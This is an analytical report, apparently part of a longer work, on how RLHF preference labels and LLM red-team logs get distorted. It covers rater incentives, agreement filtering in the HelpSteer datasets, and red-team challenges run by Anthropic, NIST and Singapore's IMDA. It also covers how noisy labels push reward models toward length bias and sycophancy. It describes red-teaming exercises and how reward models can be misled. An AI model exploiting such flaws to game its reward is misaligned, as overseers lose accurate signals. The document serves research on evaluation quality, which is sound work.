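A bias towards the first response is easier to detect. If software randomises the order, the first response should win half the time, whatever raters value. If it consistently wins more often, raters are biased towards it, and this bias should grow as the time limit gets shorter.

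The other pressures also lead to predictions that a vendor could test:

| Pressure | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Daily quota | Raters contradict themselves more often when they are behind | Repeat some comparisons late in the shift, with and without a quota |
| Same pay for every task | Raters spend little extra time on hard tasks and make more mistakes on them | Pay a random half by the hour |
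| Work outside a rater's expertise | Fluent responses with a planted error win more often | Give the same comparisons to specialists |
| Penalties only for missing harmful content | Raters label more borderline responses harmful | Penalise false alarms equally for a random half |
| Raters using AI | Labels match a popular chatbot's choices more closely | Compare them with labels from supervised raters |

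Existing datasets can't replace these experiments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets usually lack information on raters' workload, breaks and time on task. MultiPref records how long raters took, but not why a rater was quick. Someone who decides in 20 seconds may have skipped the reading or may have found one response clearly better.

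## Agreement checks, consensus meetings and filtering

A careless preference label looks just like a careful one, so vendors check for careless work by comparing a rater's labels with labels from other people, such as the developer's staff, a reviewer or other raters. Honest raters with minority opinions also do badly in these comparisons. If the vendor turns these raters away or deletes their labels, agreement rises, and the developer may report that agreement as evidence of good data.

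### Choosing raters

Developers commonly screen raters on how well they agree with one another and with experts, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). InstructGPT is an old but well-documented example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers checked how closely candidates' rankings of responses and flagging of sensitive content matched their own. They also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. They hired about 40 people, who later agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no similar information for GPT-4 and later work.

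Screening can raise agreement even if nobody's judgement improves. Suppose half of the candidates agree with the staff on 85% of comparisons and the other half on 65%. If their disagreements with the staff are independent, two candidates picked at random agree with each other on 62.5% of comparisons. With a cut-off of 75%, roughly what OpenAI used, only the first half are hired, and two of them agree on 74.5%. The rejected candidates may have been careless or may have had different tastes.

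This is reasonable if raters are supposed to stand in for the developer, but it makes their agreement poor evidence of what people in general prefer. It can also make the finished model look better than it is, because a model that has learned its raters' quirks will score well with them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with labels from Scale AI, calls it "perilous" to have the same raters train a model and evaluate it.

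### Hidden test items and reviewers

After hiring raters, a vendor can mix test items into their work, with answers it has already set. This works well for factual questions, but the "right" answer to a preference question may only be a staff member's opinion. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. Someone who picks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, so the test catches guessers. A careful rater who agrees with staff on 85% of such comparisons has an 83% chance of passing, but an equally careful rater who agrees on 75% has only a 41% chance.

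Reviewers can have a similar effect. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling in *The Consensus Trap* and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often prioritise complying with the client over giving their honest view, to avoid losing money. A rater who knows that a reviewer likes short answers has a reason to choose them.

Vendors can also score raters against the majority, but the result is misleading if the majority includes the rater's own vote. If three raters each choose between two labels by tossing a coin, any two of them match 50% of the time, but each matches the majority 75% of the time. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) acknowledges this circularity in its own measure of agreement on video labels.

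### Paying raters to match

Economists call it output agreement when a worker earns money for giving the same answer as another worker. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer B, and a rater gets paid only for matching a randomly chosen colleague. If the others answer honestly, a rater who prefers B gets paid 40% of the time for saying so and 60% of the time for saying A. Each rater who switches makes honesty less profitable for the rest:

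| B-preferring raters who say A | Labels for A | Chance of pay for saying B | Chance of pay for saying A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Half | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row the record is unanimous and everyone gets paid, although 40% of raters still prefer B.

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), raters earn more by answering honestly if, whatever answer they reach, they think a colleague is most likely to have reached the same one. This is plausible for factual questions, since a rater who has just watched a program crash will expect a colleague to see the same thing. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a worker thinks there is a 70% chance that a colleague has the same answer, so an honest report earns more than a false one. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) adds that the method can produce truthful answers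 when most of the crowd is right.

The condition can hold for preferences too, as long as raters don't know which side is more popular. A new rater who prefers B and thinks every possible split of opinion equally likely should treat her own preference as some evidence that B is popular, and expect a colleague to choose B two times in three. She does best by answering honestly until she learns from rejected work what the others usually choose, so experience could make raters less honest.

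Raters can also settle on an answer that few of them prefer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that workers can all earn the maximum by giving the same answer, whatever they think. They may not need to talk to each other to do this. If everyone expects the others to pick the longer response, each can earn more by picking it too.

Hidden test items don't fully solve this. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared a scheme that only checks some answers with schemes that also reward workers for matching each other's answers. The matching schemes needed at least as many checks as the checking-only scheme before honesty became the best outcome for everyone.

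A vendor can create the same incentive to conform without paying a bonus, by giving less work to raters who often disagree with others. Raters for the dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues had less reason to conform, because they earned an hourly rate of $28 to $90, depending on education and country, and the researchers told them to give their own opinion instead of applying a rubric.

### Consensus meetings

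A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian, in a report that Casilli reproduces, that colleagues judged the same cases and had to meet when they disagreed. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Researchers told the newspaper that this kind of collaboration can improve accuracy, but Casilli warned that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

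This is one person's account, and some meetings presumably do help. If one rater has found that a response cites a court case that doesn't exist, the other should change their label. But the final labels would also match if one rater had simply given in. To tell the difference, a vendor could save each rater's label from before the meeting and have a specialist check a sample of the changes on factual questions. If meetings improve accuracy, more labels will change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

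### Removing raters and votes

HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4, went through most of these steps. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three closest sets of scores. The vendor, Scale AI, had at least two people review each rater's work, and removed work by raters who it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. The team and the vendor also clarified the guidelines as the work went on.

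Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after the team dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still disagreed too much. Clearer guidelines may have produced a real improvement, but the published figures don't separate it from the effect of removing annotations that disagreed. In all, the vendor and the team discarded about half of the annotations.

Vendors can also remove the wrong people. Business Insider reported in 2025 that a Scale AI spreadsheet listed nearly 1,000 contractors as "mistakenly banned". An error rate can't be calculated without the total number of bans, but the list shows that a ban is weak proof of bad work. Removing honest raters can change results as well as shrink the dataset, as it might have done with the harm verdicts that flipped in PluriHarms.

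Dropping votes can raise measured agreement without any rater changing their mind. If five raters split 3 to 2, four of the ten possible pairs agree, three within the majority and one within the minority. If the developer then keeps only the three most similar votes, all the remaining pairs agree.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured agreement on one set of comparisons before and after this kind of filtering. Raters used the scale from -3 to 3 with no zero that HelpSteer3-Preference later adopted. The last column of the table shows what the same rules would do to three votes chosen by rolling a die:

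| Stage | Weighted kappa, real votes | Weighted kappa, dice |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 | 0 |
| Keep the three closest votes; drop comparisons where they span more than two points | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| Also drop comparisons that average out at zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The filtered figures are almost useless as evidence of reliability, because random votes would do nearly as well. The 0.489 in the first row is better evidence that the real votes were much better than random. The share of comparisons discarded also supports this, since the two-point rule removed 10% of the real comparisons but would remove 72% of those with three random votes.

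The filter never drops a comparison with five valid votes, however divided the raters are, because at least three of the votes must fall on the same side of zero, and votes on the same side can't be more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues, who used the same rule for HelpSteer3-Preference, say that a wide spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, but the rule doesn't distinguish between these problems.

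Filtering can also raise agreement by removing harder items. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), filtering texts by one rater's labels raised a measure of agreement between the other two raters from 0.38 to 0.49. According to the paper, such a figure describes the items that remain and is not a corrected version of the original.

### What the dissenting votes were about

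In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind HelpSteer2, including those from comparisons the original release had left out. They examined these votes alongside MultiPref, which has four votes per comparison. Raters diverged in 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons and 39% of MultiPref ones, even excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences.

The researchers then read samples of the divergent comparisons and assigned causes, sometimes more than one to a comparison:

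| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters comes from individual taste rather than rater error. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a sensible person could prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one. However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with one another about them (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). Errors in the responses also played a part in about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, where one rater may have missed a mistake.

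### Taking the majority

Developers often reduce the remaining votes to a single label. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. But if 60% of people prefer response A, majority voting exaggerates A's lead. A majority of three favours A about 65% of the time, a majority of five about 68%, and with enough voters A wins almost every time. Adding voters makes the label a more reliable record of which response is more popular, but the label doesn't show how many people disagree.

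When the number of votes is even, there may be no majority. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines this in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group would not vary. When a group splits, its winner depends on how the researcher breaks the tie. Across the five tie-breaking rules Jha tried, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

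When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This figure and the 2.5% appear to describe the same 265 or so comparisons, first as a share of the 2,885 in which each pair agreed, then as a share of all 10,461. When Jha used the labels to rank six AI models, both groups' labels produced the same ranking, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed these disagreements.

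Researchers need a record of the votes to make these checks, and they can also use it for other kinds of training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of votes for each response instead of a single winner, so a 60–40 split remains distinct from a unanimous vote.

### Crimes cancelled after recording

Police forces also remove entries from their records. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that forces later cancelled 3.1% of recorded crimes and 7.3% of recorded rapes. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 involving rape. In over 800 cases they found no evidence that anybody had told the victim about the cancellation.

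About 20% of the rape cancellations were wrong, compared with the 80% that James Patrick, the London constable, had estimated for sexual offences in the files he reviewed. The two figures cover different places and offences, but the gap is a reason not to generalise from one insider's sample.

Police need stronger grounds to cancel a crime record than a developer needs to drop an annotator's vote. Under North Yorkshire Police's *National Crime Recording Standards Procedure*, a crime normally stays on record unless officers find and document "additional verifiable information" that no crime took place, or another accepted reason applies, such as a duplicate entry. *Outcomes framework guidance* (2026), the current national guidance, gives each reason a code and requires the force's crime registrar to authorise cancellations for rape and homicide. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording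 Standard* has a similar rule.

The Home Office has since made it easier to cancel a crime record when there is enough evidence that no crime took place. The sign-off required depends on how serious the offence is, according to Solicitors Journal's *Home Office announces changes to police crime recording processes*. The Home Office also publishes data on cancelled crimes, as its *Police recorded crime* shows, so outsiders can see how often forces cancel records.

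A vote filter, by contrast, drops a vote because other people voted differently, and needs no new information about the responses or the rater. The published HelpSteer3 rows omit the discarded votes, so an inspector could not repeat HMIC's review on those votes.

### When filtering is justified

Some filtering is necessary because raters do submit spam, and no developer should train a model on it. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that noisy labels can also make it harder for a model to learn which responses deserve high scores. A reward model trained on their data scored 88.8% on a standard benchmark, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's older HH-RLHF data scored 73.9%. The two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and guidelines, so filtering may explain only part of the gap.

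A developer has good grounds for removing a label when the evidence against it doesn't depend on which response the rater chose, such as when the rater submitted a verdict before the responses had loaded or gave contradictory answers to the same factual question. Disagreement is also a fair reason if the answer can be checked, as with the JavaScript program, and somebody does check it. On a question of taste, disagreement is a reason to look more closely at the rater's work, but it isn't enough to justify removing the label.

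The number of dissenters also matters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four votes, because a lone dissenter among three raters may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two raters making random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. That ratio is roughly right if 1% of clicks are mistakes but closer to ten if 10% are, so a developer needs some idea of the error rate before concluding that two dissenting votes reflect genuine disagreement.

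The purpose of the labels also limits how they should be filtered. As the rap-lyrics example showed, filtering labels to match the developer's standard can make them useless as evidence of public opinion or as votes.

A developer that keeps the discarded labels can check what its filter removed. If the rejected raters were guessing, they should have chosen the longer response about half the time. If they chose the shorter one 70% of the time while the remaining raters preferred the longer one, the filter has probably removed a preference for shorter responses. The check works best when software has randomised the order of the responses, so that a spammer who always clicks the first one doesn't appear to have a preference about length.

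## What gets into a red-team log and what is left out

A red-team log has much in common with a police file of arrests. An offence enters the file only if it happened, an officer was in a position to find it, and somebody decided to record it, which, as Black saw on patrol, officers sometimes chose not to do. In the same way, a failure enters a red-team log only if the model fails, a tester looks in the right place, and someone records the result as a failure:

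recorded failures = attempts × true failure rate × chance of recording

The true failure rate is the only term that describes the model. The other two depend largely on whom the organisation running the test recruits, what it asks them to try, and what it tells them to count as a failure. The formula also leaves out false entries, which are harmless responses that someone logs as failures, and some logs contain many of them.

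### When testing follows the log

Suppose a model fails on 5% of attempts in each of two areas, hate speech and medical advice. Testers make 900 attempts in the first and 100 in the second. They recognise every hate speech failure but miss half of the medical ones, because they can't tell good advice from bad. On average, the log will contain 45 failures for hate speech and 2.5 for medical advice.

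The developer then decides to test hardest where the failures seem to be, and divides each new round of 1,000 attempts in proportion to the failures recorded in the round before:

| Round | Hate speech attempts | Medical attempts | Hate speech failures recorded | Medical failures recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 947 | 53 | 47.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 973 | 27 | 48.6 | 0.7 |

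Hate speech's share of attempts rises from 90% to about 95%, then 97%, although the model is equally bad in both areas. If the developer used the whole log instead of the latest round, the share would reach 96% in round 3 instead of 97%. If testers recognised every failure in both areas, the share would stay at 90%, and hate speech, judged by the number of failures, would still look like nine times the problem.

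Dividing failures by attempts gives failure rates of 5% for hate speech and 2.5% for medical advice. This removes the effect of uneven testing, leaving only the effect of uneven recording. But it works only if the log includes unsuccessful attempts.

### The precedent from predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol, one of the best-known systems, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that the records used as input showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other areas. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived,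 based on public health data. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, reports that the algorithm would have sent officers back to communities they were already over-policing.

According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The study therefore shows what the algorithm can do with selectively collected data, not what happened in a real city. Red-team logs still resemble drug arrest records, because a failure is found only when a tester looks for it.

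In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used an urn of red and black balls to prove how such a loop works. Each colour stands for one of two areas. Each day a ball is drawn at random, the only officer goes to the area it stands for, and the ball is put back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on which balls are in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. Unequal recording would have the same effect on a red-team log, because a failure that nobody records would not draw more testing to its area.

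Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where the police are. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first should get 47.6% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 37.6% if residents' reports have a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46.4% if they have half. Complaints from a chatbot's users could have the same effect, at least for failures that users recognise and report.

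The wider difficulty is the selective labels problem, in which people learn the outcome only for cases that an earlier decision selected. An employer sees how well people work only if it hires them, and Ensign and colleagues note that reoffending data exist only for prisoners who are released. Similarly, a red-team log doesn't record how the model would have answered prompts that nobody tried. In some exercises, nobody grades the conversations that testers chose not to submit.

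A developer can limit the loop by reserving some attempts for areas where the log shows few failures. In the example above, if the developer split 200 of every 1,000 attempts equally between the two areas and allocated the rest according to the latest round's results, hate speech's share would settle at about 82% instead of approaching 100%.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

The rules of four exercises show how differently organisers fill in the other terms of the formula:

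| Exercise | What counted as a success for the tester | Reward | Who could overrule the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's log, published 2022 | Whatever the crowdworker considered harmful, self-rated from 0 to 4 | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Reviewers re-rated 1,000 attempts in a separate experiment |
| US pilot, 2024 | The application gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information | High scorers could join a later exercise | Professional assessors made their own judgement |
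| Singapore, 2024 | A biased response to an ordinary-looking request, within three prompts | Points and prizes | Graders, with the organisers deciding disputes |
| Singapore, 2026 | A hidden code, obtained by a permitted technique | Points and token prizes | Software that checked the code |

In the first of these, crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attempts. When Ganguli and colleagues left out these self-ratings and compared only the reviewers' verdicts of success or failure, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The crowdworkers seem to have judged their own attempts slightly differently from people who only read them. Some crowdworkers had asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. A crowdworker could therefore have recorded a fluent but useless answer as a serious failure by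 the model.

The US pilot was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers tried to make chat applications reveal television spoilers, ignore dietary requirements or invent travel information. NIST (2025) also defines refusing to share permitted information as a failure, though the same refusal would count as a good result in a log that records only harmful answers.

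According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, testers reported how many of their attacks had worked, and assessors also judged the conversations against set criteria. Across the whole pilot, which included ordinary use as well as red teaming, the assessors gave 185 verdicts of "yes, a violation", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". They gave no verdict in another 223 cases because of an earlier answer. A second set of figures, which NIST calls calibrated, has 49 yes and 218 no. Violations make up 29% of the definite verdicts in the first set and 18% in the second. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from assessors changing their minds and how much from a different mix of conversations.

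Singapore's 2024 challenge tested models for cultural bias. Nine countries each sent five testers and a grader, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). IMDA, the government agency that ran the event, reports in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) that its own staff graded the English entries and each country's grader handled those in that country's language. Graders accepted 49.2% of the responses that testers had flagged in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA treats this as indicative evidence that safeguards may be weaker in languages other than English.

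There are at least two other possible explanations. National teams competed for prizes, so graders had a reason to favour compatriots, although there is no evidence that any did. The rates also leave out every conversation that testers did not flag. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations in each language, and the model fails in 100 of each. If they flag every failure in both languages, plus 100 doubtful cases in English and 50 in the regional language, accurate graders will accept 50% of the flagged conversations in English and 67% in the regional language, even though the model is equally safe in both.

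The acceptance rate for red-team submissions can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per submission or per conversation. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, a set of slides on a public event in 2023, reports that participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 responses, of which graders accepted 2,702. Graders therefore accepted 42% of submissions, but only about 15 submissions per 100 conversations. The slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.

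In Singapore's 2026 challenge, software replaced the graders. Testers had to make simulated applications leak a hidden code, and the software checked their submissions. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) measures success as a share of all attempts, and reports a higher rate in regional languages than in English for three of four technique types. This is better evidence of a language gap than the 2024 figures, though it concerns leaked data, not bias. Testers also faced the same seven tasks in both languages, so practice in one may have helped them in the other.

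A hidden code is easy to check, but it defines failure narrowly. Testers would earn no points if the application insulted them or revealed only half of the code, or if they used a forbidden technique to make it leak the code.

### Leaving the decision to software

Researchers often use automated evaluators because people can't read every response. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of "harmful", and 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluator to decide what was harmful.

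The researchers then ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models. Depending on the evaluator and the model, the failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One researcher also labelled every response by hand and found 48 failures. Comparing four of the evaluators with those labels gives a rough estimate of each one's chance of recording a failure, and of its false entries:

| Evaluator | Labelled failures it recorded, out of 48 | Other responses it recorded |
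|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation recorded 58 failures, the total closest to 48 in the table, but only 13 matched the researcher's labels. It has no category for misinformation, and it flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. Its missed failures and false entries were similar in number, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought it fairly accurate.

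The choice of evaluator can also change which model looks safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of one model's responses as failures and 1.9% of the other's, while OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, respectively. The hand labels showed little difference between the two models. Wan and colleagues treat the hand labels as one explicit standard, not as the truth, because they came from a single person who could not verify every claim.

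### What the rewards encourage

Some crowdworkers in the 2022 log reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay per task, which rewarded speed. Many such entries may test only a single idea.

Singapore's 2024 rules discouraged this by giving ten bonus points for every ten unique successes. But they gave three points for a success that took one prompt, two points for two prompts, one point for three, and none for more, because IMDA wanted short entries to build automated tests from. Of the accepted entries, 86.1% took a single prompt. IMDA reports this as a sign of how easily bias appears, but it also shows testers responding to the scoring. We can't tell from the log how many failures emerge only in longer conversations.

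Under the 2026 rules, a task lost value as more people solved it, which encouraged testers to work on different problems. Rare failures were therefore worth more than common ones. This suits a search for new faults, but it makes a tester's score a poor measure of how often an application fails.

Rewards can also influence who tests next. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise held with the ARIA pilot, in which 457 people enrolled and tried to produce as many violations as possible. The organisers chose the team for a later exercise on office software from the 30 highest scorers. These were presumably skilled testers, but they had shown that skill on spoilers, meals and travel. Someone good at finding a less common kind of failure might not have made the list.

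### Where the attempts went

The number of attempts, the first term of the formula, is often the most uneven. About 46% of the attempts in the 2022 log were on a single model, because Ganguli and colleagues needed its responses to train a reward model. A count of failures by model would mostly reflect this decision. They avoided the problem by comparing average scores, and their main results held up when they accounted for the most prolific and most effective crowdworkers.

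Their log also has omissions that calculation cannot correct. The models had learned from computer code, but nobody tried to make them write harmful programs. The researchers' own informal testing also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the released data. Anyone who took the log as a complete list would have concluded that these weaknesses did not exist. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a later Amazon competition on AI-assisted programming, in which five teams designed automated attackers and five designed defences. If coding failures appear in one log but not in another, the difference may therefore be no evidence of which models write safer code.

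In Singapore's 2024 challenge, gender bias accounted for more accepted entries than any other category, and IMDA suggests that the breakdown could help developers decide where to strengthen safeguards. Setting the accepted entries beside the flagged ones makes this look doubtful:

| Type of bias | Share of flagged entries | Share of accepted entries | Flagged entries that graders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
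| Gender | 25.8% | 26.1% | 61% |
| Geography or national identity | 23.1% | 22.6% | 59% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 22.9% | 22.8% | 60% |
| Socio-economic | 19.3% | 19.0% | 59% |
| Specific to one country | 9.0% | 9.5% | 64% |

Graders accepted about the same proportion in every category, so the ranking of failures almost entirely reflects what testers flagged. Testers may have flagged more gender bias because the models showed more of it, or because the testers spent more time looking for it. There is no way to tell which without the unflagged conversations. A developer who focused on gender because of this ranking could start the same kind of loop as in the hate speech example.

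What a red-team log records also depends on when each model was tested. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a challenge with $171,800 in prizes, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts and recorded 62,000 successes. Two models were added towards the end and received fewer attempts. Gray Swan ranked models by success rate, which corrects for the number of attempts but may not correct for testers having less time to learn the later models' weak points.

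### Logs that show diligence

A company may also commission red teaming to show a client or regulator that it has tested its model. Such a log, like the clinic files Garfinkel studied, can be good evidence that people did their duty but of little use for learning anything else, including how the model fails.

The formula suggests two ways to keep the number of failures low without improving the model. One is to test areas where it already does well. If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts in one area and 10% in another, 10,000 attempts in the first will find about 10 failures and 500 attempts in the second will find about 50. The first log looks more thorough and more reassuring. The other is to define failure narrowly, though a vendor that earns a bonus for each failure has an incentive to define it broadly.

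Public evidence of how often this happens is scarce, partly because companies choose what to publish. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong reasons not to share their findings, which can be embarrassing or sensitive. In Gray Swan's challenge, seven models remained anonymous at their developers' request. Kennedy and colleagues tried to address several criticisms of in-house red teaming, including that testers may know too much about the system, come from too narrow a range of backgrounds, and rely on the developer's own categories of harm.

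A reader can look for signs that a log had a practical purpose. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends naming the person who will decide what to do about the results, because an exercise can otherwise produce an impressive report that nobody acts on. It also recommends recording exactly what the testers attacked, including the model's version, instructions, filters and tools. A regulator who has only the model's name can't tell whether the company tested the product it sells.

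Red teamers can fairly argue that a log meant for finding faults need not be representative. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer should fix it even if only one tester in 500 discovers the problem. It can also make sense to spend most attempts on the worst harms, even if they are rare. Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red teaming as coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system can cause harm, rather than an estimate of how often it does.

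This is a good defence of uneven testing, but assessing coverage requires a record of which areas nobody tested. If a log contains only successful attacks, readers can't tell an area that withstood 5,000 attempts from one that nobody tried to attack.

Developers and governments use these logs for more than finding faults. Anthropic's 2022 log supplied training data, and IMDA plans to build benchmarks, or standard tests, from the 2024 challenge. If those benchmarks are weighted towards single prompts, as the log is, a model that becomes biased only in the fourth exchange will pass.

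## What distorted labels do to a trained model

Random errors in preference labels narrow the gap between the scores learned for two responses, while errors that lean one way can reverse it. The type of error matters more once the developer trains a language model on those scores. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A, and 10% of labels flip at random. The record will show 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

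Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter of two answers, but because they are in a hurry, raters pick the longer one in a fifth of cases regardless of preference. The shorter answer then gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the labels. Its reward gap changes from 0.41 in its favour to 0.08 against it, so the reward model wrongly ranks the longer answer higher.

More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. In the second example, the longer answer would win a majority about 66% of the time with 101 labels and almost always with 10,000.

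A bias toward longer answers reverses close preferences most easily. If a share p of raters truly prefers the shorter answer, that answer loses when raters pick the longer one regardless of their preference in more than 1 - 1/(2p) of cases. This threshold is 38% when p is 80%, 17% when p is 60%, and 4% when p is 52%. Random flips reverse the order only if more than half of the labels flip.

### From a score gap to a habit

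Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an idealised formula for how training on the scores changes a language model. A response's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score).

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a model starts out writing both responses equally often, the two examples develop as follows:

| β | A's share, accurate labels | A's share, random flips | Longer answer's share, accurate labels | Longer answer's share, hurried raters |
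|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 12% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | under 0.1% | 83% |

Stronger training makes randomly flipped labels almost irrelevant, because response A was already ahead. It also turns a tiny error in favour of response B into a strong tendency.

### Experiments with random errors

Wu, whose participants defended choices they had never made, also deliberately swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two small reward models on the results and tested them on unaltered pairs. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. Yet with 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy (how often it scored the chosen response higher) fell by only 0.9 percentage points,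 so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice the bad labels.

Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Somebody found the bug months after the dataset's release by inspecting the data by hand.

In Wu's experiment, random label errors strengthened the link between a response's length and its score. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, although the swaps had nothing to do with length. One possible reason is that length is an easy pattern to learn, so the model still learns it when errors obscure subtler patterns.

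The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the smaller model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs. When the 30% with the smallest gaps were swapped instead, it changed its choice on 40%. Wu's explanation is that the model learns more from close pairs. That seems incomplete, since a wrong label on an easy pair should cause an even larger adjustment. The result is still worrying, because raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that error rates in public datasets range from minor to nearly 50%. Such estimates may count differences in taste as errors.

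Wu tested how bad labels affect the answers a user would get by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and using each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained with half of its labels swapped made picks no better than random, as judged by the reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew, so those scores alone would have suggested that the selection was working.

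*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) appears to show more tolerance of corrupted labels, partly because it measures corruption differently. Its reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when the researchers made 25% of labels arbitrary, and to 0.757 at 50%. An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time by chance, so making 50% of labels arbitrary is roughly like reversing 25% of them. Performance also held up under a systematic shift in the ratings. A consistent error can be harmless if, for example, a rater says "much better" whenever others say "better" but still picks the same winner.

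### Errors that follow a feature of the response

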